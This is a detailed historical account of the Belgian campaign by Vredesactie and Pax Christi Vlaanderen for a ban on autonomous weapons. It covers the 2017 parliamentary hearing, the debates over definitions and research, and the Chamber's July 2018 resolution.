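# The campaign of Vredesactie and Pax Christi Vlaanderen against killer robots in Belgium

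## The two organisations and what they ask for

Vredesactie ("Peace Action") and Pax Christi Vlaanderen are two peace organisations in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Both call for a ban on autonomous weapon systems, or "killer robots", which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. They want governments to agree on a treaty against such weapons, and Belgium to push for it. The Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of Belgium's federal parliament, adopted a resolution in favour of a ban in July 2018, seven months after 116 scientists had asked for one in an open letter. Members of the Chamber have since tried to write the ban into law.

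Vredesactie and Pax Christi Vlaanderen come from different parts of the Flemish peace movement. The Dutch organisation PAX and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition formed in 2013, also work on autonomous weapons. It is easy to confuse the names and to credit one group with another's work.

### Vredesactie

Vredesactie grew out of the Internationale van Oorlogstegenstanders (IOT), the Flemish section of War Resisters' International, a pacifist network that began in the Netherlands in 1921. The IOT first focused on conscientious objection. Angillis (2021), in *De Internationale van Oorlogstegenstanders (1965-1991)*, traces it to the circle around Jean Van Lierde, who refused military service in 1949, spent fifteen months in prison and then fought for a legal status for objectors. Belgium introduced that status in June 1964, and the IOT was founded in 1965. Members had to sign the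 network's declaration that war is a crime against humanity and that they would not support any war. The IOT later took on an army reform plan (1973), the purchase of F-16 fighter aircraft (1975) and the nuclear missiles of the 1980s. It became the Forum voor Vredesactie in 1991 and is now called Vredesactie.

The IOT was never large. *Oud en nieuw in één. De vredesbeweging als atypische nieuwe sociale beweging* (Stouthuysen, 2004) puts its membership at about a thousand in the 1980s. Angillis, who found hardly any archives from the period, gives no exact figure.

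Vredesactie still quotes the 1921 network's declaration and describes itself as a pluralistic movement for a society that settles conflicts without violence or the threat of it. It trains activists, supports non-violent direct action and goes to court. Together with CNAPD, another Belgian peace organisation, it sued the Flemish government over Flemish involvement in producing military transport planes for Turkey. Its main arms campaign, I Stop the Arms Trade, concerns export rules and companies' influence on policy. Killer robots do not appear in its self-description from around 2020, so they were probably a smaller subject for Vredesactie than the arms trade. A demand for human control over weapons also fits awkwardly with strict pacifism, because it accepts that people will go on using weapons, so Vredesactie probably supports the ban as a minimum.

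### Pax Christi Vlaanderen

Pax Christi began in 1945, with help from the French church, as an attempt to bring French and German Catholics together. According to Stouthuysen, it had become the official peace organisation of the Catholic Church by about 1950. A Belgian section started in 1952. It worked almost entirely through parishes, Catholic schools and other Catholic organisations, and kept its distance from day-to-day politics. In 1972 it split into a Flemish and a French-speaking wing. The Flemish wing had 5,000 members in the 1980s, which made it by far the largest peace organisation in the country. Stouthuysen writes that it often had to be more cautious than its allies because it linked the peace movement and the Catholic world.

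The organisation still has the same name and, like Vredesactie, is based in Antwerp. It had the equivalent of 5.4 full-time employees in 2024, according to a company register entry, Companyweb's *Information about P.C.V*. Pax Christi Vlaanderen (2025) bases its work on "humane values and Christian inspiration" and divides it into security and disarmament, conflict areas, and peace and spirituality. Its methods are milder than Vredesactie's and include lectures, film screenings, silent circles, open letters and postcards to political prisoners in Russia, though it also joins demonstrations. On weapons, it follows the UN treaty that bans nuclear arms, and a list by ICBL-CMC includes it among the Belgian members of the landmine and cluster munition coalition.

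*Manifest voor vrede* (Dutry, Gorrebeeck and colleagues, 2022), a manifesto from Pax Christi Vlaanderen's working group on disarmament, argues for collective security, the idea that states keep the peace by guaranteeing one another's safety. This position differs from the absolute pacifism of the War Resisters. Merel Selleslach, who co-wrote the manifesto, also lobbied members of parliament on killer robots in 2021. Despite their different outlooks, both organisations help coordinate a Belgian platform of some 65 organisations, according to Europe for Peace and Solidarity's *Note politique autour de la guerre en Ukraine* (2023).

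### PAX and the coalition

PAX is a separate organisation from Pax Christi Vlaanderen, though their roots are related. According to PAX, Catholics in Utrecht founded the Dutch branch of Pax Christi in 1948, it joined forces with an interchurch peace council in 2006, and the combined organisation took the name PAX in 2014. Pax Christi Vlaanderen is therefore a sister organisation of one of the two bodies that formed PAX, and has never been PAX's Belgian office. The two work together. In its account of the 2018 resolution, PAX wrote that it had worked for the text "together with colleagues" from Pax Christi in Flanders, but did not mention Vredesactie.

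PAX helped to set up the coalition in 2013 and sat on its steering committee. The membership of the two Flemish organisations is less clear. Stop Killer Robots' *The Ypres Peace Prize*, about a visit to Belgium in November 2021, calls Pax Christi Vlaanderen a "campaign member", so it had joined by then. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), as the coalition then called itself, had earlier named the umbrella body Pax Christi International as a member, but that does not make each national branch a member in its own right. Vredesactie signed a joint appeal in 2021, which shows that it supported the coalition's aims but not whether it was a formal member. Neither organisation gives a joining date in its description of itself.

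The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) records small grants for 69 projects in 34 countries, including Belgium, and credits "campaigners in Brussels" with the Belgian resolution. It does not name the grant recipients or any Belgian organisation, so it does not show whether Vredesactie or Pax Christi Vlaanderen received a grant. The coalition had 100 member organisations at the end of 2018 and now has more than 250.

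### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The one that Belgian politicians and campaigners use most comes from the Red Cross and is based on a weapon's "critical functions" of selecting and attacking a target. The Green member of parliament Guillaume Defossé adopted it in a proposal to the Chamber, *Voorstel van resolutie betreffende een internationaal verbodsverdrag op dodelijke autonome wapensystemen* (Defossé, 2021). In the wording he quotes, selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against it, damaging it or destroying it. A weapon is autonomous if it can do both without human intervention, regardless of its size or whether it flies, sails or drives.

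A remotely piloted armed drone falls outside this definition because a person, who may be thousands of kilometres away, picks the target and decides to fire. Belgian politics has kept the two subjects partly separate. The title of the Belgische Kamer van Volksvertegenwoordigers' *Resolutie om de inzet van "killer robots" en gewapende drones* (2018) mentions both, but the Chamber's defence committee later separately debated whether to arm Belgian drones, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium delays decision on arming future drones*.

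Automatic defence systems are hard to classify. Belgian frigates carry a rapid-fire gun against incoming missiles, which leave the crew only seconds to react. Once the crew has switched the gun to automatic, it finds and shoots at the missile by itself. The Red Cross definition, read literally, covers the gun. Defossé avoids this problem by classing "automated" weapons, such as sea mines and anti-tank mines, separately from autonomous ones.

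Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British organisation that helps to coordinate the coalition, thinks this is the wrong line to draw. In November 2021 she described to the defence committee a process that all these systems share (*Leadership at the Belgian parliament on regulating autonomous weapons*). A person activates the weapon, its sensors collect data, and software compares the data with a "target profile", a set of characteristics such as those of an approaching missile. When the two match, the weapon applies force. Between activation and attack, the user does not know exactly where, when or against what the weapon will strike. The longer this period and the larger the area, the less control the user has.

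On this view the frigate's gun belongs to the same family as a killer robot but leaves more human control in place. The gun protects one ship, for a short time, against one kind of object. The coalition's working definition was already based on control. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018) wrote of systems that operate "without meaningful human control" in the critical functions. That is narrower than the Red Cross wording, but it requires a definition of "meaningful". The campaign uses the phrase to mean that a person has real control over the selection of targets and the use of force. Wareham conceded that views differ on what exactly this requires, and wanted states to settle the matter in treaty negotiations.

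### The case for a ban

Both Flemish organisations signed GRIP's *Carte blanche* (2021), an op-ed by 15 organisations. It appeared on 4 May 2021, just after Belgium took the chair of the UN talks on killer robots, and contains the ethical, legal and security arguments that the wider campaign uses.

The ethical argument is that a machine should not decide who dies, because this reduces a life-and-death decision to a calculation. PAX's *10 reasons to ban killer robots* calls letting a machine decide a breach of human dignity and the right to life. An event announcement by Pax Christi, which Croonenberghs posted on a Greenpeace site, uses the phrase "digital dehumanisation". The op-ed cites a poll in which 67% of respondents called it wholly immoral to leave such a decision to a machine, which shows that the intuition is common but doesn't prove it right. One strength of the argument is that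 better engineering cannot answer it, since it applies even to a weapon that never hits the wrong person. For the same reason, it will not persuade someone who judges weapons only by how many people they kill.

The campaigners see two legal problems. The first is that humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, and the op-ed expresses doubt that a robot could do so, above all in wars between an army and irregular fighters. Defossé wrote that no one could yet program all the nuances of human communication into an algorithm, a claim about the technology of 2021 that weakens as the technology improves. The second problem is who answers for a war crime that a machine commits. Better software does not resolve this, because a commander who could not foresee the attack and a programmer who never saw the battlefield can still each blame the other.

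The security argument is about what happens when many states have these weapons. The signatories expected a new arms race, a lower threshold for going to war, accidents as fighting speeds up, and governments that turn the weapons on their own people. Defossé illustrated the danger with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of a missile attack to be a false alarm. Defossé acknowledged that no autonomous weapon was involved, but the story shows how important human doubt can be.

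Opponents can also use the fear of an arms race to argue against a ban, because a country that renounces these weapons alone may fall behind others that build them. In 2025, Kjell Vander Elst of the liberal party Open Vld made a related argument, that a ban would hamper research and development in the defence industry. A Belgian ban would do little by itself to stop an arms race, so the security argument, unlike the ethical one, depends on a treaty.

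### From a ban to "prohibit and regulate"

The coalition's first demand, made by its coordinator at the time, Human Rights Watch (2018), was a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The 2021 op-ed repeated this demand and added that a treaty should secure adequate human control over all other weapon systems. It asked the foreign minister to accept nothing less than a mandate to negotiate such a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 agreement under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

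Minor gave the committee a more exact version. A treaty should prohibit two kinds of system outright:

- those that target people;
- those that their users cannot meaningfully control, for instance because machine learning has made their behaviour too hard to understand or because they go on changing during use.

All other autonomous weapons would remain legal but regulated. Users would have to limit the type of target, the area and the duration, and understand what the system will do. Minor noted that armed forces already work within many such limits when they use missile defence, so the frigate's gun could stay in use.

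She expected most states to find the ban on targeting people easy to accept, since few automatic systems that target people are in use and a treaty already prohibits anti-personnel mines. The op-ed that Vredesactie and Pax Christi Vlaanderen had signed six months earlier did not include this separate ban. PAX's *Killer Robots* makes the same general division between weapons to prohibit and weapons to regulate.

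The word "preventive" is now dated. The op-ed stated that killer robots did not yet exist, but PAX now points to a UN report on the Kargu, a weapon used by fighters in Libya that could attack without a data link to its operator. PAX also points to the growing autonomy of loitering munitions in Ukraine, which circle over an area until they find a target.

### Why Belgium, and why a law

Campaigners had a good reason to try Belgium. It was the first country to ban anti-personnel mines by national law, which PAX and Defossé date to 1996, and the first to ban cluster munitions, in 2006. Treaties followed in 1997 and 2008. PAX holds that the Belgian laws "played a crucial role" in the negotiations, and Defossé that they gave them impetus. The order of events is consistent with this, and Human Rights Watch confirms that Belgium took a leading part in the diplomacy on mines. But PAX and Defossé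 wanted Belgium to act first again, and their judgements do not show that the treaties would have failed without the Belgian laws. The comparison is also weak because a landmine is an object that a law can describe, while Minor told the committee that autonomous weapons are not a particular class of hardware.

The government also showed signs of sympathy. Steven Vandeput, then defence minister, said in 2015 that the prospect of killer robots gave him "cold shivers". But by May 2018 Belgium had not publicly supported a treaty, as Human Rights Watch complained.

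The Chamber adopted a resolution that July, whereas the mine and cluster munition bans were laws. In a resolution, the Chamber asks the government to do something. The Chamber can press the government to comply, but no court can enforce the request and no one breaks the law by ignoring it. A bill (*wetsvoorstel*) is a law proposed by members of parliament. It has no force until parliament adopts it, and then it binds everyone, including later governments, until parliament changes it. The bills on killer robots sought to amend the Weapons Act of 8 June 2006.

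Campaigners have sometimes blurred the distinction. PAX announced in 2018 that the Belgian parliament had "voted to ban killer robots". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*, written after the committee vote, was more careful, noting that the ban still had to be "turned into law". But it also quoted the MP Hendrik Bogaert as saying that "the political decision has been made". Seven years later the defence committee voted down a bill that would have given that decision legal force, The Brussels Times' *Commission rejects Groen proposal to ban 'killer robots'* (2025) reported.

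## The first proposal, the scientists' letter and the hearing, 2016 to May 2018

Two Green members of the Chamber, Benoit Hellings and Wouter De Vriendt, made the first attempt to commit Belgium to a ban. Their proposal for a resolution, DOC 54 2219, dates from the parliamentary year 2016–2017. They probably wrote it before December 2016, since they later had to update its reference to a UN review conference held that month. As its title stated, they wanted to prohibit the production, trade and use of fully autonomous weapons, as well as research into them. The defence committee discussed the text at four meetings between May 2017 and May 2018, which Vandenput and Thiery (2018) summarised on its behalf in *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van “killer robots” en gewapende drones*.

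De Vriendt told the committee that such weapons did not exist yet but that the technology for them did. He pointed to a Samsung sentry gun on the border between North and South Korea, which still waited for a person before firing but could also fire automatically. He asked Belgium to ban such weapons by law and work actively towards a ban under the CCW. Hellings wanted the Belgian ban to cover the police as well as the army, so that no future defence or interior minister would have to decide whether to buy a killer robot.

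De Vriendt also cited a recent Ipsos poll in which 63% of Belgians were clearly opposed to killer robots. Vandenput and Thiery record the percentage but not the sample, the question or the publisher, and they do not connect the poll with Pax Christi Vlaanderen. Without the question, readers cannot tell whether respondents were thinking of weapons with no human control or of military robots in general. The figure suggests that opposition was common in Belgium but gives little indication of which ban people wanted.

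The Greens held only one of the committee's 17 seats, so they could not pass the proposal alone. The four governing parties held 11: the Flemish nationalists of N-VA, the liberals of MR and Open Vld, and the Christian democrats of CD&V. Peter Buysrogge of N-VA credited the Greens with raising the subject but found the definitions too loose, and suggested a hearing with scientists and ethicists. Hellings agreed and wanted AI companies to attend too.

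### The letter of the 88

An open letter from Belgian researchers in robotics and AI appeared on 6 December 2017, the day of the hearing. The Brussels Times' *Scientists call for prohibition of “killer robots” in open letter* reported that 88 scientists had signed it and that it came out a few hours before a parliamentary session on killer robots. The article does not date the session, but it was almost certainly this hearing, because Daniel Kayser of PAX mentioned there that Belgian scientists supported a ban and cited that morning's newspaper *De Standaard*.

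The signatories wanted the federal government to ban killer robots nationally and Belgium to join the international movement against them. They argued that these weapons would:

- seriously threaten international law and human rights;
- make it more likely that wars break out, and let them grow to a scale not yet seen;
- feed an arms race and the escalation of conflicts;
- leave it unclear who is responsible when a robot gets out of control.

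According to Human Rights Watch, the scientists also warned of a threat to human dignity and asked the government to support a new treaty.

Most of these points concern war and law, on which a roboticist has no special authority. The letter mattered politically because opponents of the proposal feared for Belgian research, while 88 of the researchers concerned were asking for a ban. De Vriendt had already made this argument in May 2017 about an international appeal by more than 3,000 scientists.

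The number of signatories is uncertain. De Vriendt still spoke of 88 in May 2018, while Human Rights Watch gave 116 on the same day. More people may have signed after December, or the higher figure may be a mix-up, because 116 company directors, including Elon Musk, had signed an international appeal that The Brussels Times mentions in the same article.

There is no record of who organised the letter. The Brussels Times mentions an accompanying communiqué but does not name its sender or any of the letter's signatories. Kayser cited the letter within hours of its publication, which shows that PAX knew of it and found it useful, but not that PAX had arranged it. The timing suggests that someone planned the letter around the hearing. No similar link to the letter is documented for Vredesactie or Pax Christi Vlaanderen.

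### The hearing of 6 December 2017

The committee heard eight witnesses in two sessions. PAX was the only campaigning organisation among them. Neither Vredesactie nor Pax Christi Vlaanderen testified, and the committee's report does not mention either.

Nicolas Lange, from the Defence ministry's legal directorate, spoke first and said that the Belgian armed forces did not favour a ban. He said that the weapons did not exist and perhaps never would, and that he considered existing international law sufficient. The ministry already had a committee that checks new weapons against that law, as a protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The committee advises the Chief of Defence, who can allow a weapon, refuse it or attach conditions. Lange also saw no gap in responsibility. He argued that a commander answers for the choice of target, just as he can be answerable when his soldiers break the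 law while carrying out his order.

Lange then listed the features that, in Belgium's view, make a weapon fully autonomous. Such a weapon finds its target and decides to use lethal force without any human involvement, cannot be deactivated or switched to remote control, and can redefine its own mission. If a weapon must have all of these features, as the French text of the report says, one with an off switch does not qualify. On that reading, the definition that Belgium was defending in Geneva would have banned very little, because few armies would want a weapon that met it. Lange himself remarked that weapons without control fit badly into a chain of command.

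Georges Heeren represented the technology federation Agoria and the defence industry group BSDI. He criticised the Greens' definition, under which a weapon selects and attacks targets "without meaningful human intervention". He said that missiles on Belgian navy ships already did this, and that a riot dog trained to attack people not in uniform did too, in a sense. In each case a person makes one decision, to activate the weapon or let go of the dog, and remains responsible for it. Heeren thought no one could stop the technology, because it comes from civilian research. He wanted the state to certify weapons as it approves cars, and his proposed test was whether the machine makes fewer mistakes than its operator.

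Heeren had said that a fully autonomous weapon was by definition safe from hackers because it has no link to an operator. When Alain Top, a Flemish socialist, doubted this during questioning, Heeren conceded that hackers could get into any system during its development or use.

Denis Jacqmin of GRIP, a Brussels research institute on peace and security, compared three definitions. The American one covers any weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without an operator, which includes systems already in service. The British one requires a machine that understands intentions at a high level, which may never exist. He found the Red Cross definition, which is based on critical functions, the most usable. His comparison showed the Greens' main difficulty, which was to find a definition that covered weapons that might actually be built without banning existing ones that nobody objected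 to.

Buysrogge asked whether GRIP wanted a total ban. Jacqmin set out the options without choosing one, although GRIP published the joint op-ed for a ban four years later. He suggested that states could regulate autonomous weapons by confining them to places such as the deep sea, space or demilitarised zones, keeping them out of cities, prohibiting self-learning and requiring that a person can always switch them off. He also said that some missiles already had a fully autonomous mode, but that soldiers did not use it, apparently because they preferred to stay in control.

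The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, of Delft University of Technology, supported a ban but criticised the reasoning behind the proposal. The Greens had used the story of Stanislav Petrov to show that a human must stay "in the loop", meaning that the machine cannot act without a person. Santoni de Sio replied that Petrov's presence alone had prevented nothing. Petrov also understood the warning system well enough to see that the alarm did not look like a real attack, and he was willing to act on his doubt. A Tesla driver who died in 2016 was formally in charge behind the wheel but had left the driving to the autopilot. A law that only requires a person somewhere in the process would allow this purely formal control too.

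Veli Yüksel of CD&V concluded from the first session that no witness had called for a general ban. Santoni de Sio corrected him, saying that he did want one because the risks were too high given the current state of the technology, and that parliament could always lift a ban later.

The second session was much more favourable to the Greens. Danny De Schreye, who had worked on AI at KU Leuven for 35 years, argued that a machine allowed to decide to kill must also be able to decide not to. That takes moral judgement, which requires common sense and general knowledge of the world. He said researchers had no idea how to build this, though he expected it to come, perhaps in twenty or thirty years. The rapid progress of AI since 2017 has weakened this part of his case.

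De Schreye's other argument, which does not depend on the date, was that AI solves problems differently from people. A chess computer calculates millions of positions a second, while a human champion looks three or four ahead. If a machine ever handled moral questions, it would do so with an intelligence unlike ours, and he wanted to ban weapons that relied on it. Opponents of a ban could use the same example, since the chess computer wins. His argument only works for someone who thinks it matters how a decision to kill is made, as well as whether it is correct.

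Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, gave reasons to think so. His first was that only humans are full moral agents, because moral judgement requires emotions that machines lack. His second was that a machine cannot die and has nothing to lose, so it cannot understand what it does to a person when it kills. This second argument does not rule out remotely piloted drones, because their pilots, though safe themselves, know what death is, but Coeckelbergh had separate objections to killing at a distance. He thought a national ban had little point in military matters and that Belgium would do better to press for cooperation in Europe and beyond.

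Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, fully endorsed the proposed national ban on developing, producing and using these weapons. His main reason was that self-learning systems are "black boxes" whose logic even their designers cannot follow, and that no formal method exists to verify the outcome. But he suggested that the text mention the intention to kill, and perhaps leave room for systems that neutralise a threat, such as a home-made drone used by terrorists. He also wanted parliament to ban use rather than research, because use is easier to check and to define in law, and research loses its appeal once no one may use the result. Top objected to the first suggestion, because a machine allowed to "neutralise" threats could one day be used against demonstrators.

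Kayser spoke last and asked the Chamber to adopt the proposal. PAX did not object to military robots that carry supplies or clear mines, but it insisted on meaningful human control over weapons, which he explained more fully than anyone else that day. An operator must take part in the decision on each individual attack, have adequate information about the situation on the ground and enough time to decide, and know how the weapon works. The results must remain predictable and open to checking. Taken literally, these requirements rule out the automatic gun on Belgian frigates, which leaves no time for a decision on each attack. Elizabeth Minor's 2021 version deals with that case better.

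Members had asked whether a ban would have any effect. Kayser's best example of a ban that worked was the one on blinding lasers. States could easily have built them but agreed to prohibit them first, and he said no one had developed or used them since. He thought an international ban would be the most effective, and that a national one would be an important step towards it.

### Would a ban choke research?

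Most of the academics at the hearing wanted to prohibit the weapons, but several warned against prohibiting research. The governing parties took up this warning. When the committee returned to the text on 24 January 2018, Tim Vandenput of Open Vld, later one of the two rapporteurs, called a ban on research unacceptable. He said that the internet had begun as a project of the American defence department in the 1960s and that fortunately nobody had forbidden it. In May he added that much of this research happens in small companies that grow out of universities, and that a ban would show contempt for them. Hendrik Bogaert of CD&V argued more carefully that civilian and military research are not always easy to tell apart.

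De Vriendt answered by pointing to the treaty against chemical weapons, which prohibits their development but leaves civilian chemistry alone. The chemical industry has not suffered. Hellings made the same comparison with nuclear technology. These examples show that a state can forbid a military application without forbidding the science, but the line may be harder to draw for AI. An inspector can find a nerve agent, whereas software that recognises faces for a shop may serve much the same function in a weapon. De Schreye and Kayser had offered a better answer at the hearing, which was to allow the components but prohibit combining them into a weapon.

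The Greens did make concessions. Amendment 9 stated that the ban would not apply to research into civilian autonomous technology or into autonomous weapons over which an operator keeps meaningful control. The last amendments came on 29 May 2018, a day before the committee's next meeting. In amendment 14 (*Voorstel van resolutie betreffende een verbod op het onderzoek naar, de vervaardiging*), De Vriendt and Hellings (2018) replaced "research" in the title with "development" and removed "trade". They explained only that the title had to match the requests in the text.

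This did not satisfy Buysrogge, who asked what "development" meant. De Vriendt replied that research into such systems was unacceptable if it led to the development of a killer robot. Buysrogge then asked whether the Greens were against developing killer robots but not against research that could lead to them. Hellings answered with his nuclear comparison, saying that the ban concerned the weapons and not AI as such. This did not resolve the problem, since a researcher often cannot know in advance what a result will lead to. The sponsors had already been inconsistent on this point at the hearing, where Hellings described the aim as prohibiting research into technologies with these possible consequences, while De Vriendt limited it to research that could serve no other purpose.

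### Can the weapon be defined?

The second objection was that it was unclear exactly what the Chamber would be banning. Karolien Grosemans of N-VA, who chaired the committee, noted in January that no universal definition existed and that the proposal did not supply one. Vandenput asked whether the text meant a single weapon or a whole network, and later said that he preferred to wait for an internationally agreed definition.

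The French-speaking socialists proposed the Red Cross definition in amendments by Jacques Chabot. He admitted it was broad enough to include some existing weapons, but he wanted members to read it together with the rest of the Red Cross position, which also considers the context, the type of target and the range. On that reading, the frigates' defences were justified, and strict rules could govern them.

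The Greens De Vriendt and Hellings took a narrower approach, limiting the ban in amendments 12 and 13 to fully autonomous weapons "without meaningful human control over their critical functions". In amendment 12, they also asked the government to argue in Geneva for negotiations on a new protocol to the CCW. The new wording combined the Red Cross's focus on critical functions with the campaign's standard of meaningful human control, and partly addressed Santoni de Sio's criticism. But the Greens did not specify what makes control meaningful, and left out Kayser's list of conditions, which would have helped.

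Hellings tried to reassure the majority on 30 May 2018 that the armed forces could go on using AI in radar and defence systems, for instance to search for targets. He wanted to prevent Belgium from buying weapons, or joining weapons programmes, in which an AI system takes the final decision to kill. Vandenput answered that even then, humans would have written the software. When De Vriendt asked whether he did not support a ban on producing killer robots, Vandenput replied that a killer robot is really a combination of different materials, technologies and systems.

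Yet Vandenput and Buysrogge told the committee that they opposed machines that make life-and-death decisions. Their demand for clarity was reasonable, but waiting for an international definition meant Belgium could not lead as it had on landmines. Waiting was also hard to reconcile with Lange's testimony that Belgium had already proposed a definition in Geneva. The majority did not propose that definition or any other as an amendment to the Greens' text.

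Human Rights Watch had expected a vote that day and urged members not to hesitate. It counted 26 countries in favour of a ban and saw a chance for treaty negotiations in 2019, after Austria and other states had called for them at a UN meeting in April. The committee did not vote. Bogaert and Buysrogge asked for more consultation to seek a consensus, and Hellings welcomed the offer. Five weeks later the committee was considering a different text, written by the governing parties.

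## The resolution of July 2018

The governing parties' text is dated 15 June 2018, sixteen days after Bogaert and Buysrogge asked for more time to seek a consensus. Buysrogge was the main sponsor. Vandenput, Yüksel, Grosemans, Richard Miller of MR and Rita Bellens of N-VA also signed, so all four governing parties were represented. They tabled it on 27 June as DOC 54 3203, a year and a half after Hellings and De Vriendt (2016) tabled theirs.

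In their explanatory note, the sponsors called killer robots unworthy of a civilised country. They preferred a worldwide ban, but thought Belgium could set an example by renouncing the weapons without waiting for other countries. They also wrote that automation had reduced errors and casualties in military operations. They did not want to slow research, only to keep the Belgian armed forces from using the results to kill people in war.

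### From committee to plenary

On 4 July the committee joined the two proposals and decided, by 9 votes to 2, to work from Buysrogge's. Hellings objected that the majority had discussed his text at four meetings and then written a new one instead of amending it. Stéphane Crusnière, a French-speaking socialist, called the new text a step backwards. Bogaert said the majority had started afresh because members disagreed about research and development.

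The committee adopted the preamble and the first request unanimously. The other three requests each passed with 9 votes in favour and 4 abstentions, and the whole text passed by 9 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Vandenput and Thiery do not record who voted which way. The Greens' proposal and all its amendments lapsed. Bogaert became a co-sponsor of the new text the next day.

The full Chamber adopted it on 19 July with 126 votes in favour, none against and 12 abstentions. According to the roll call, the abstainers were:

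- Hellings and De Vriendt, the two Greens behind the original proposal;
- the socialists Alain Top and Jacques Chabot;
- Filip Dewinter, Barbara Pas and Jan Penris of the far-right Vlaams Belang;
- Raoul Hedebouw and Marco Van Hees of the far-left PTB;
- Hendrik Vuye and Veerle Wouters, who formed a group of their own;
- Aldo Carcaci of the small right-wing Parti Populaire.

Hellings and Top had argued in committee that the text was too narrow, and Chabot had wanted the Red Cross definition, which the text lacks. These objections probably explain their abstentions and De Vriendt's. The contents list of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Integraal verslag met vertaald beknopt verslag van de toespraken* (2018) shows that Top and Chabot both spoke on the vote. The other eight abstainers belonged to groups without a seat on the defence committee, so its debate does not show their reasons.

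Nine other Greens voted in favour, and so did Crusnière, despite his criticism. Most of the opposition evidently preferred a limited ban to none. The Greens and socialists who abstained had all worked on the earlier proposal, which suggests they were protesting against what had become of it, not against a ban.

### The four requests

The Belgische Kamer van Volksvertegenwoordigers adopted a text with four requests to the federal government, all worded exactly as the sponsors had tabled them.

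In request 1, the Chamber asked the government to take part in UN working groups, particularly under the CCW, to help agree on a definition of "killer robots" and on which weapons it covers. Belgium was already doing this and had proposed its own definition in Geneva, which probably explains why the request passed unanimously.

Request 2 was to campaign internationally, with like-minded countries, for a worldwide ban on the use of fully automated killer robots and armed drones. This was the main diplomatic gain, since Belgium had not yet publicly supported a treaty. The Greens had wanted the government to argue for talks on a new CCW protocol, but the request mentions neither a treaty nor negotiations. A minister could therefore comply by speaking in favour of a ban without backing any particular negotiation.

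In request 3, the Chamber asked the government to ensure that the Belgian armed forces never deploy killer robots in military operations. It is the only request that limits what Belgium itself may do, and it allows no exceptions. Its weakness is that the Chamber left the definition of a killer robot to the international talks. Until those produce one, the government can decide for itself which weapons count. If it chose the narrow definition that Nicolas Lange of the Defence ministry had presented at the hearing, the armed forces would give up almost nothing.

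Request 4 was to support the development and use of robot technology for civilian purposes. It restricted no weapons and was mainly a response to the fear that a ban would harm research. It also did not rule out military robots, since a government can subsidise civilian robots and pay for military ones as well, although Miller thought the sponsors had clearly ruled out military purposes by mentioning only civilian ones.

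### What the Chamber left out

Hellings told the committee that the new text was narrower than his own because it covered only use, and only by the army in military operations. It therefore did not cover the police, and he cited the semi-automatic weapons of the Israeli security services as a warning. A Belgian company or university could also still develop a killer robot and sell it to anyone except the Belgian army.

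Miller replied that the responsible governments supervised arms exports strictly, and that the resolution would make it impossible to export killer robots from Belgium. However, none of the resolution's four requests concerns exports, and the Chamber addressed them to the federal government, while the regions license most arms exports. Miller himself had just criticised the Greens for their part in export decisions when they were in the Walloon regional government.

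Miller had also signed a more detailed text. In *Voorstel van resolutie over een actieve bijdrage van België*, Miller, Thiéry and Jadin (2018) asked the government to help negotiate a CCW protocol banning autonomous lethal weapons and to defend human control over decisions to kill. They wanted to prohibit the financing, purchase and use of such weapons within Belgium, and to have the ministry's legal review committee examine every new weapon bought by the state or produced in Belgium. Their proposal, DOC 54 3219, is dated 11 June, four days before the joint text, but they did not table it until 5 July, the day after the parliamentary committee had voted.

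This liberal proposal would have prohibited more activities than the resolution, but only for a small group of weapons. Its three sponsors meant only systems that did not yet exist and that would act unpredictably, adapt to a changing environment and operate without human supervision. All three voted for Buysrogge's text on 19 July.

The table compares the three proposals. For the Greens, it shows the scope in the original title, with the changes they proposed in May 2018.

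| | Greens (2219) | MR (3219) | Adopted resolution (3203) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by the army | Ban | Ban | Never in military operations |
| Use by the police | Included, according to Hellings | Not mentioned separately | Not mentioned |
| Production | Ban | Ban on financing it | Not mentioned |
| Research and development | Ban on research, later on development | Ban on financing development | Not mentioned |
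| Trade | Ban, removed from the title in May 2018 | Ban on purchase | Not mentioned |
| Possession | Not in the title | Ban, following from the ban on purchase | Not mentioned |
| International aim | CCW protocol against development, production and use | CCW protocol with a preventive ban | Worldwide ban on use |

### Does a ban on use include production?

Top asked the committee why the resolution did not explicitly prohibit production and possession, as Belgium had done with anti-personnel mines. Bogaert answered that the word "ban" also covered production and military research and development. Buysrogge agreed about production and added that if the army may never deploy killer robots, it obviously may not buy or own them either.

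Buysrogge's point about the army is reasonable. An army has little reason to buy a weapon it is never allowed to use, although it might want a few to test its defences against them. But the argument does not extend to companies and universities, which can develop or make a weapon without using it.

Bogaert's reading is hard to reconcile with the wording. The four requests use the word "ban" (*verbod*) only once, in "ban on the use". The title and the aim stated in the sponsors' explanatory note both concern deployment by the Belgian armed forces. Miller's other proposal also shows that the majority could mention financing, purchase and possession when it wanted to. Above all, Bogaert had told the same meeting that members could not agree on research and development, so it would be odd if they had prohibited military research in a text that does not mention it.

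If Bogaert was right, the majority had accepted most of what the Greens wanted. His version, which allowed no military development of robot weapons, was stricter than their amendment 9, which made exceptions for research. Yet Buysrogge rejected that amendment because he found it unclear what it would still allow, and he presented his own text as clearer.

Hellings and Top had the better case on the wording, but neither tabled an amendment to add production or possession, which would have made the majority vote on its own interpretation. An MP can still use Bogaert's and Buysrogge's statements to remind a minister of what the sponsors said they meant, but those statements did not settle the resolution's meaning. A proposal submitted to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives in the 2020–2021 session summarised the resolution simply as providing that the army will never deploy killer robots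 in military operations.

### The armed drones

The resolution contains no request to keep the Belgian army from using armed drones, although its title alone suggests that the Chamber wanted this. Request 3, on the army's own conduct, concerns only killer robots. Armed drones appear in request 2, on the worldwide ban, where the two language versions differ.

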